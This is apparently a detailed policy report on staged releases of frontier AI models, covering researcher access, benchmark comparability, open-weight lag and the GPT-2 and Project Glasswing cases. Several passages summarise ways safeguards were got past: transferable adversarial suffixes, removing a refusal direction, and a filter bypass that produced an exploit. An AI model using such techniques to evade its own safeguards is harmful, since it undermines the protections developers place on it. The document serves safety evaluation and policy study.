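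Several researchers said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to speak to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantial conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

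Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, but the agreement gives it material that outsiders rarely see. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the work, but criticised OpenAI for falling short of its promise.

One of the more useful terms lets Apollo publish the questions it could not assess and explain how redactions weakened its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a result is unfavourable. Readers can then give less weight to a reassuring conclusion whose evidence they cannot see, although they still have to trust Apollo.

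The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest but leaves others. An evaluator that needs future access has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. According to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. The six companies in the White House accord will also choose their own auditors.

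### Why independent studies are hard to replicate

EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who devised the six levels of release, said an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other researchers can repeat a test only if they can use the same model under similar conditions and at a price they can afford.

Limited previews initially prevent most outside researchers from testing the model themselves. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations for nine weeks before it released Fable 5 to the public. During that time, most outsiders could check individual software flaws that Anthropic described, but they could not measure how often the model found them, because that requires access to the model.

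After general availability, price becomes a larger obstacle. Suppose a study runs 500 tasks five times each, and every run uses as many tokens as the earlier example job. The study would cost $750 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $7,500 on Fable 5. Repeating the Fable 5 study would cost a second team another $7,500. A researcher with a small budget can do fewer runs, but this makes it harder to distinguish a real difference from chance.

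Filters can change what a researcher measures. Suppose Fable 5 answers 90% of a set of biology questions correctly, and Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that the filters flag, answers 70% correctly. If the filters flag a quarter of the questions at random, the measured score will be 85%. If an update makes them flag 40%, the score will fall to 82% even though neither model has changed.

Anthropic changed these filters only weeks after launch. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software flaws, and it wrote a demonstration exploit for one of them. Their report led to the government's export controls. Anthropic retrained a filter to block the technique in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that the new filter would also flag more harmless requests during routine programming. A programming study from before the suspension might therefore give a different result if repeated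 after 1 July.

Researchers can count the flagged requests using the notices that Fable 5 displays. They should report that count and separately score the questions that Fable 5 answered itself. Those questions may be easier or less sensitive than the full set, so their scores cannot show how the unrestricted model would perform.

The Amazon report also shows why researchers need access to several models. Without a comparison, a result from the newest model can look more alarming than it is. Anthropic repeated the exploit demonstration with weaker models, including Haiku 4.5, and every model it tested could reproduce it. This supported the company's argument that the bypass had not exposed abilities unique to Fable 5.

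Developers' terms commonly forbid customers to bypass safeguards or use a model's answers to train competing systems. These rules can protect against misuse and copying, but safety research sometimes requires similar behaviour. A researcher who submits thousands of jailbreak attempts may look like an attacker and lose their account halfway through a study.

A developer may also retire the model before anyone repeats the work. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API less than five months after launch. Google planned to redirect all Gemini 4 Argon requests to Carbon nine weeks after Argon's general release. A researcher who requested Argon after that date would get answers from Carbon, which could be worse for a study than an error message.

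In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw its programming model Codex. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that about 100 academic papers had used it. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply to keep using Codex, which showed that a developer could preserve access for research without continuing to sell the model to everyone.

A model may behave differently over time even if its name stays the same. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on recognising prime numbers. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, though a drop on one narrow task does not show that GPT-4 became worse overall. Because results can change between versions, researchers need to record exactly which version they tested, but this helps only while the developer keeps that version available.

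### Research that needs the weights

Researchers need a model's weights to measure or alter activity inside it, to calculate exactly how changing an input would change the output, or to have full control over further training. OpenAI and Anthropic rarely publish the weights of their models, so outsiders usually do this work on open models, often small ones.

The largest open models are expensive to study. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs about 1,600 GB of memory, which takes three of the eight-chip servers in the earlier cost example. At $20 an hour each, they would cost about $10,000 a week. Experiments that retrain the model would need much more memory. A research group might instead spend the same money testing a smaller model many times.

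When V4 was released, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* noted that DeepSeek itself said the model was three to six months behind the leading frontier models. That gap may not matter for basic questions about how language models work, but it matters more for studying abilities that have only just appeared in closed models.

Evidence is mixed on whether findings from small models carry over to larger ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing one pattern of internal activity made each model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. This is good evidence that the effect is common across that range, but V4-Pro has 22 times as many parameters as the largest model studied.

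Attacks give a more direct test, because researchers can develop them on an open model and then try them on a closed one. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Andy Zou and colleagues used two open models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, to find strings of text that made models comply with harmful requests. The attacks worked on GPT-3.5 more than 85% of the time and on Google's PaLM 2 66% of the time, but on Claude 2 only 2.1% of the time.

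The open models were trained partly on ChatGPT conversations, which may explain why the attacks worked so well on GPT-3.5. Similar training could therefore matter more than similar size. The experiment showed that testing a small model can reveal a real weakness in a much larger system, but the attacks' success rate on one closed model was a poor guide to their success on another.

Some behaviour changes with model size. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic compared models' answers with and without written reasoning. On most tasks, the answers of larger, more capable models depended less on that reasoning. Someone who had studied only a smaller model might have trusted the larger model's written explanations too much.

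A developer can check whether a method works on its own large models. Anthropic researchers first separated the internal activity of a tiny one-layer model into recognisable concepts. In 2024, they applied the same technique to Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle model of its family. This showed that the method could work on a commercial model, but outsiders could not repeat the experiment without Sonnet's weights. The result also did not guarantee that the method would work on Opus, the largest Claude 3 model.

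Studies of open models are most useful for finding mechanisms, building tools and discovering kinds of failure. They are weaker evidence about how often a failure will occur in a particular closed model. Testing several sizes helps, because a result that is stable from 7 billion to 700 billion parameters is more likely to hold at the next size than one that varies with size.

### Ways to widen research access

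The simplest remedy is to give researchers credit towards the cost of using a model. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 in API credit. The full amount would pay for 333 of the example jobs at Fable 5's price, or about 13% of the 2,500-run study. Credits can make a small study possible, but they do not provide early access, weights or permission to test dangerous behaviour.

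Programmes could help researchers replicate findings by keeping fixed versions of a model available to them after general customers lose access. Developers would have to reserve some computing power and maintain old software, but for far fewer users. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes later research possible only if Anthropic also lets someone run the models.

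Researchers who test safeguards need protection as well as access. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers not to sue people who study safety in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws. They also asked developers not to close these researchers' accounts for doing the work, and proposed an independent process to hear disputes.

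The second commitment may be harder to keep, because a company often cannot tell at first whether a person is testing a safeguard or trying to misuse the model. Approving researchers beforehand would help the company tell them apart but could exclude independent researchers. Letting people appeal a suspension would be open to more of them, but a researcher might lose days of a short study while waiting.

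Changing copyright law alone would not solve this. In October 2024, US copyright officials rejected a request for an exemption to protect research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. They found that the main obstacles came from companies' control of their services and accounts, not from the copyright rule in question. A promise from the developer can address those obstacles directly. Anthropic lets researchers report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a channel on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, but this is narrower than the protection Longpre and colleagues proposed.

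A more ambitious idea is to let an independent board decide who gets early access. Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford University set out a version in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* (2022). It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer describes the model and the kinds of access it can offer.
2. Researchers explain what they want to study, what access they need and how they will limit the risks.
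3. The board approves or rejects each proposal.
4. The developer gives the approved researchers the access they need.

Such a board could choose a critic whom the developer would have turned away. It could also publish its criteria and require researchers to share their results, which might reduce the advantage of people with friends inside a company. Unless a law required the developer to join and carry out the board's decisions, the board would still depend on the developer to do both voluntarily.

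Slow review would be a serious problem. A board that took 30 days to judge a proposal would miss the whole 13-day preview of GPT-5.6, but would leave researchers about a month with Mythos Preview before Fable 5's release. The board could work faster by approving teams and general research plans before a model was ready, then checking only the details once the preview began.

The board would also need different rules for different kinds of risk. A study of political bias might need only ordinary access, while a study of cyberattacks could require secure computers and advance notice to the owners of vulnerable software. Giving both teams the model's weights would create unnecessary risk, because anyone who copied them could keep using the model after the study ended. For most projects, the developer could run the model itself and let approved researchers inspect the information they need.

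## Comparing models released at different times and to different users

People choosing a model or judging which developer is ahead often start with published benchmark scores. Staged release makes those scores harder to compare. A developer may have tested a version that customers cannot use, or given its own model a more favourable setup than its rivals' models. Outsiders may be unable to repeat the test. Even when the scores are sound, one developer's lead over another can change by weeks or months depending on which release dates a reader compares.

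### Scores with and without safeguards

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, with its product safeguards turned off. The customer version refuses to write exploits, so a customer who repeated the test would probably get a score near zero. The 100% helps estimate what an attacker could do after getting around the safeguards, but it doesn't help a customer decide whether to buy Astra for security work.

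A table can also list a score under the name of a model that didn't earn it. OpenAI's launch table gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 30.4% on ExploitGym, a similar test, but according to a footnote, the score belongs to Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards. Comparing it with Astra's 42.4% is reasonable, because neither model had its full safeguards. But a customer using Fable 5.1 would probably get a much lower score.

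Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2 mixes versions in a similar way. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, the score in the Fable 5.2 column is 76.3%, but it belongs to Mythos 5.2. The same row lists 67.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic labels these versions clearly, but notes in a footnote that the companies' scores come from different tasks. The 15-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber could therefore reflect easier tasks rather than a better model.

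Safeguards affect scores more in some subjects than in others. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research on a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with safeguards and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. By contrast, OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and medicine benchmarks because the models refused most of the questions.

A tester can also let an older model answer whatever the newest one refuses, as happens for many customers. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, did this with Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in The Batch newsletter, Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as its substitute scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 alone. Because that score combines the work of two models, it is a good guide for customers but probably understates what Fable 5 could do without filters.

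### Differences in test setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. An adapted harness for OpenAI's models also preserves their earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

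| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | No score in OpenAI's announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the adapted score for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the standard score comes from ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted in November.

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, and many people repeated the comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol, a large improvement but smaller than the popular figures suggested. Comparing scores from different harnesses would also make GPT-6.2 Astra look 37 points better than GPT-6 Astra, when the difference is 7.6 points with the standard harness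 and 0.1 with the adapted one.

The harness affected Astra's score more than how long it reasoned. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, well above its best score in the standard one. The adapted run that reached 99.9% also cost less, $18,817 compared with $26,098.

OpenAI says its changes match real-world use better and do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, so the adapted score may be closer to what a company building on OpenAI's service would see. The standard score is better for ranking developers because every model gets the same interface.

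Limits on a test can also exaggerate the difference between two models. In OpenAI's test of recently disclosed software flaws, Astra scored 39.0%, about seven times Sol's 5.5%. But the test stopped each attempt after 300 turns, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this lowered Sol's score. Sol scored 11.5% in a run where it hit fewer limits, and Astra's score would be about 3.4 times that.

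Developers usually publish a model's best score across all effort levels, which set how much the model reasons before it answers. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at the highest effort and 35 at the lowest, and the highest effort cost about ten times as much per task (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Published scores can also change after a launch, so a reader who copies one should record the date. Constantin reports that OpenAI revised five of Astra's scores within days.

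### Models that outsiders cannot run

*Behold Mythos!* reported that no independent evaluations of Claude Mythos 5 were available at launch. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was as capable as Fable 5, which outsiders could test, so Fable 5's results were a rough guide to Mythos 5's general coding and reasoning. Fable 5's filters activated on hacking, biology and chemistry, so the main evidence of Mythos 5's abilities in those areas was Anthropic's own figures.

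Outsiders sometimes cannot run either model in a comparison. When OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 preview on 26 June 2026, it said its Sol model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI said it had tested every model with the benchmark's own harness and repeated the runs, which makes the claim more credible. But both models were then available only to selected organisations, so most readers had to trust OpenAI's results.

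Government testers can check some of what developers claim about their models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. This supports the developers' claim that these models were much better at hacking, but it does not confirm any particular score.

Once a model is public, several groups can test it, and their results may differ. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI reported 64.6% for Astra, Artificial Analysis measured 63%, and Anthropic's later table lists 68.1%. OpenAI's score was lower than Anthropic's, so there is no sign that OpenAI exaggerated. But these scores for a single model differ by up to about five points, so a smaller gap between two models tested by different groups is weak evidence that one is better.

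### How the choice of dates changes a lead

Anthropic gave outside organisations a Mythos model before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of Anthropic's lead depends on which dates a reader compares.

| Anthropic's date | OpenAI's date | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's first outside use, 7 April | GPT-5.6's first outside use, 26 June | 80 days |
| Fable 5's general availability, 9 June | GPT-5.6's first outside use, 26 June | 17 days |
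| Fable 5's general availability, 9 June | GPT-5.6's general availability, 9 July | 30 days |

The 17-day figure understates Anthropic's lead because it compares a public launch with a limited preview. Compared at the same stage, the lead was 80 days for release to selected organisations and 30 days for release to the public. Estimating which company was ahead in research would require the dates when each first used its model internally, which developers often keep private.

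All three figures also rest on the assumption that Sol was about as capable as Anthropic's models. OpenAI's result on ExploitBench supports that assumption for one kind of hacking, but not for everything the models can do.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by finding when a closed model first performed about as well. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available, found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days in between. The average lag was four months.

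Epoch's rule favors open-weight models. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model won in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required a higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists this estimate alongside three others.

| Published | What Epoch compared | Lag |
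|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability since January 2023 | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The last two of these figures cover much narrower abilities, so the figures do not show that the lag doubled in a year. The October estimate rests on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a cybersecurity score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They include Mythos Preview (165), although the public could not use it, and warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

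*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted only closed models that the public could use. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December, it was 93 days behind, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it matched had changed. The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears, so a launch-day figure will usually be lower than an average over several months.

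Counting restricted models can make the lag much longer. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a score that Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. If Mythos Preview was already as good as Fable 5 when people outside Anthropic first used it, the lag was 238 days. If the early version that Anthropic's staff began using on 24 February was also as good, the lag was 280 days. Both longer figures may be too high, because Anthropic probably improved the model along the way. Raschka acknowledges that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

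Comparisons with open-weight models also depend on when the weights are published. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis listed Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, 12 points behind the leader, but nobody could download it for another eight days. The best models with weights already published were 26 points behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) avoids this confusion by putting models with promised weights in a separate category.

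Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions model developers cannot see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they lagged by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. When Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private tests and hidden answers in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model grew from 3 points to 12. Epoch suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more heavily for public tests. But the new index was also harder, so hiding the questions and answers may explain only part of the change.

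A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models that were four to seven months older. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". The two findings are compatible because the strongest closed models improved greatly in April. AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match those improvements.

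By most of these measures, the best open-weight models trail public closed models by roughly three to seven months. They are probably further behind the models that developers use internally, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

### Comparing sizes when the largest model is missing

If a developer has not released the largest model in a family, readers often compare that family's smaller models with another family's largest. For example, in October, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6.1 versions of OpenAI's Sol and Terra, but the newest Astra on its list was still GPT-6.

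Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts GPT-6.1 Sol only one point below GPT-6 Astra, at less than a quarter of the cost per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points higher than GPT-6 Sol, so the two GPT-6 models were five points apart. Comparing Astra only with the newer Sol could therefore understate the benefit of moving up to OpenAI's top tier.

OpenAI updated both tiers in November. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more. The difference between tiers of the same version was about five points both times, although Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between. Comparing tiers from different versions reflects both the difference between tiers and OpenAI's progress between releases, though a customer may reasonably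 prefer the newer, cheaper Sol to the older Astra. OpenAI also keeps the models' sizes secret, so even the five-point difference within a version may not come from size.

A missing model can also make a company look weak. The only Google model in OpenAI's launch table for Astra was Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper tier. On Epoch's general index, Flash scored 157 and Astra 169. Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released to the public less than six weeks after Astra's launch, scored 166. Google had already given Argon to partners on 30 September, so for almost two weeks the public scores understated what Google's partners could use.

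### Astra's launch claims

OpenAI introduced Astra as the most intelligent model in the world. In the same announcement, it published scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that put Astra fourth among the six models listed. Astra scored 61.2, behind Fable 5.1 (65.7), Opus 5 (63.1) and Fable 5 (62.1), and 0.3 points ahead of Sol.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra gave false answers less often than Sol and did better on long office projects, but scored about 80 points lower on another test of professional work. At the highest effort, Astra cost 75% more per task than Sol.

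OpenAI's claim that Astra was the best model for software engineering also had mixed support. Astra led three of the six coding tests in OpenAI's table, one of them OpenAI's own. On the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, it scored 67.0, below Opus 5's 68.1. OpenAI gave no score on that index for Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis scored at 70.

Better evidence for Astra's overall lead comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which reports that Astra came first on Epoch's general index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and Sol at 162. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. Whether it was the most intelligent model therefore depended on which tests an index included and how it weighted them.

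The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed its index by adding a test of office projects and another of long documents, removing a science test that had become too easy, and giving more weight to private questions. Astra had been level with Sol and behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On the revised index, it was four points ahead of Sol and in second place after Fable 5.1. It had done especially well on both new tests. A reader who combined scores from 3 and 4 September could mistake the change in the index for an improvement in the model.

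### Checking a comparison

1. Write down each model's exact name, the version of the benchmark and the date of the score. Do not combine scores from different versions of an index.
2. Read the footnotes to find out whether the safeguards were on and whether another model answered some of the questions. To choose a product, use scores for the version on sale. To judge the danger from misuse, use scores without safeguards.
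3. Compare the harness, the effort level, the limits on time and turns, and the cost. If they differ, look for scores from a shared setup.
4. Find out who ran the test and whether anyone else could repeat it. Treat a score that only the developer could produce as provisional.
5. To measure a lead, use the same kind of date for both models, such as first outside use or general availability. For open-weight models, count from the day people could download the weights.
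6. Check whether either developer has an unreleased or restricted model above the one in the comparison. To study the effect of size, compare models of the same version.
7. Look at a second index. If the order changes, compare the models on the tasks that matter for the decision instead of relying on an overall rank.

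## Judging whether a staged release achieved its purpose

A staged release makes customers wait and makes models harder to compare, so a developer should be able to show what it gained. It can gain time to find faults in the model, time for other people to prepare, and the option to stop before everyone has access. Evaluators have to compare each gain with what would probably have happened without staging.

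| Purpose | What counts as success | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find faults | Early users expose serious problems, and the developer fixes them before the next stage | A full release based only on the tests already done |
| Time for others to prepare | People reduce the harm the model could do before attackers have a similar one | What the same people could have done with public models |
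| Option to stop | The developer can still halt the release, and halting it would keep the capability from most attackers | What attackers could get from rivals, copies or leaks |

A lack of misuse after a release is weak evidence of success, because a model that was never dangerous would produce the same result.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a clearer success. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The comparison is simple because a developer relying on the old tests would not have known about the problems. However, the account comes from OpenAI alone.

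### The GPT-2 release of 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. It released the other three over the next nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own report on the process.

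| Month in 2019 | Model size | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper describing GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector |

Four outside institutions studied the models in the meantime. Cornell University examined how convincing their text was, and the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection.

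In Cornell's early surveys, readers found hand-picked fake news from the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 model credible about 66% of the time, compared with about 75% for the two larger models. OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The methods appendix of the Cornell study, *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), shows that the first survey used 125 people for each version of a story and tested the three model sizes on different dates. Small differences between sizes are therefore uncertain.

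A follow-up study screened the text with a script instead of a person, which was closer to how a spammer would work. Readers gave the 355-million model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. The score rose by 0.65 points between the first two models but only 0.19 between the last two, and OpenAI treated this small final increase as a reason to release the full model. The study was reasonable evidence about single news articles, but it did not show how much the full model would help with other kinds of misuse.

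The detection results were less reassuring. OpenAI's simplest detector identified text from the smallest model with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with 74%, where guessing would score 50%. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest model. OpenAI had written in August that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million.

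The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators would have reason to suspect the network was using a language model.

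OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse, especially soon after the February publicity, but no evidence that they were writing code for it. The company acknowledged that it could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing.

### Replication and the verdicts on GPT-2

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, puts the computing cost at about $50,000 and notes that the students had no previous experience with language models. It argues that many others could do the same, and that researchers need large models to detect machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to publish a replica but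 decided against it after talking to other researchers.

OpenAI could therefore no longer keep a model of this size from the public after August. It continued with its schedule until November, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release. The final stage was still useful for research, and stopping before it would have achieved little.

In 2019, OpenAI concluded that staged release and research partnerships were both worth repeating, according to MIT Technology Review. But in 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave GPT-2 as an example of treating a system with "outsized caution relative to [its] apparent power".

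Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release, accused OpenAI of rewriting history. He said that OpenAI had shared lessons at every step and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He also worried that the company was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it would delay a model.

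In 2024, Jack Clark, another member of the GPT-2 team, compared the decision to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). By then, Willison noted, anyone could train a similar model for about $20.

The delay produced useful research and gave people building detectors some material, but there is little evidence that it prevented harm. The 774-million-parameter model was almost as convincing as the full model and was public for about three months without any known large-scale misuse. This suggests that the full model was not very dangerous at the time either. Real use also revealed things the studies could not. After two years of selling access to later models, OpenAI wrote that misuse often differed from the forms it had feared most.

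### Leaks

A leak can end a staged release early. Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days into its hosted release, but its developers had planned to publish them anyway, so the leak only shortened their time to prepare. Meta lost more control over its first LLaMA models in 2023. It had offered the weights only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly about a week later.

In both cases, the developer could still look for faults but could no longer control who had the model. Solaiman and colleagues had warned in 2019 that each additional partner makes a premature release more likely. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers avoids much of this risk, because it can close a partner's account if an outsider gains access to it.

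### Project Glasswing before the release of Fable 5

Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix software flaws, a more measurable purpose than that of the GPT-2 release. Anthropic published the project's first results on 22 May 2026, 18 days before it released Fable 5 to the public.

| What the figure covers | Number by 22 May | Where the count comes from |
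|---|---|---|
| High- or critical-severity flaws in partners' software | More than 10,000 | Partners' results, added up by Anthropic |
| Possible flaws in open-source software, of any severity | 23,019 | Mythos Preview |
| Possible open-source flaws rated high or critical | 6,202 | Mythos Preview |
| High or critical ones that experts had checked | 1,752 | Six outside security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic |
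| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 | The same experts |
| Checked flaws that were real and high or critical | 1,094 | The same experts |
| Flaws of any severity reported to open-source projects | 1,596 | Anthropic |
| Reported flaws that the projects had fixed | 97 | Anthropic, which says it probably missed some |

Coopersmith (2026) quotes the last two numbers from Anthropic's public dashboard in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. They give a repair rate of 6%, which the Cloud Security Alliance also calculated. Projects had fixed 75 of 530 flaws rated high or critical (14%).

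Outsiders could check even fewer repairs. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, counted only 27 fixed flaws in the ledger on 9 June, the day Fable 5 came out. Anthropic reveals a flaw's details there only after a waiting period, so his count does not correct the figure of 97.

The low numbers were partly due to timing. Software projects conventionally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and only 63 days passed between the launch of Glasswing and the release of Fable 5. Projects also had trouble keeping up. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers, often volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

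The results may have been better inside the partner companies. Anthropic reported that Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in Firefox 150, all since fixed, which was more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. This is the best available evidence that the model itself made a difference, although Mozilla may also have put more effort into the later search. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco may fix their own software without announcing it.

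Some experts doubted that the restricted model was necessary. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic's own figures partly support him. In three weeks, customers of its Claude Security tool fixed more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. Those customers were repairing their own code, which is quicker than asking volunteers to repair theirs. For many flaws, having enough people to make repairs may have mattered more than having the best model.

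### The disputed results since June

By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, which had fixed 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026). The repair rate had doubled to 12%. These totals include flaws found by other Claude models and some found before Glasswing began, so they do not measure what the early access achieved.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure", citing 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. But most of those findings were candidates that nobody had yet reported to the software's maintainers, so the maintainers could not have fixed them. The 217 also comes from the ledger, and the dashboard lists more fixes.

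Anthropic's figure that 94.2% of checked findings were real includes real flaws that someone else had already reported. It is therefore compatible with the ledger marking about 1,650 findings as duplicates, which VulnCheck also gives as a reason to doubt it. The duplicates are still a problem, because they show that other people were finding many of the same flaws without Anthropic's help.

Other parts of the criticism are stronger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared how Claude and the maintainers rated the severity of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found 18 flaws that projects had fixed before Anthropic reported them. When Anthropic began sending reports from a newer scanning service with less human checking, the maintainers of the file-transfer tool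 curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and had not finished assessing the other nine.

### Whether a delay gives society time to adapt

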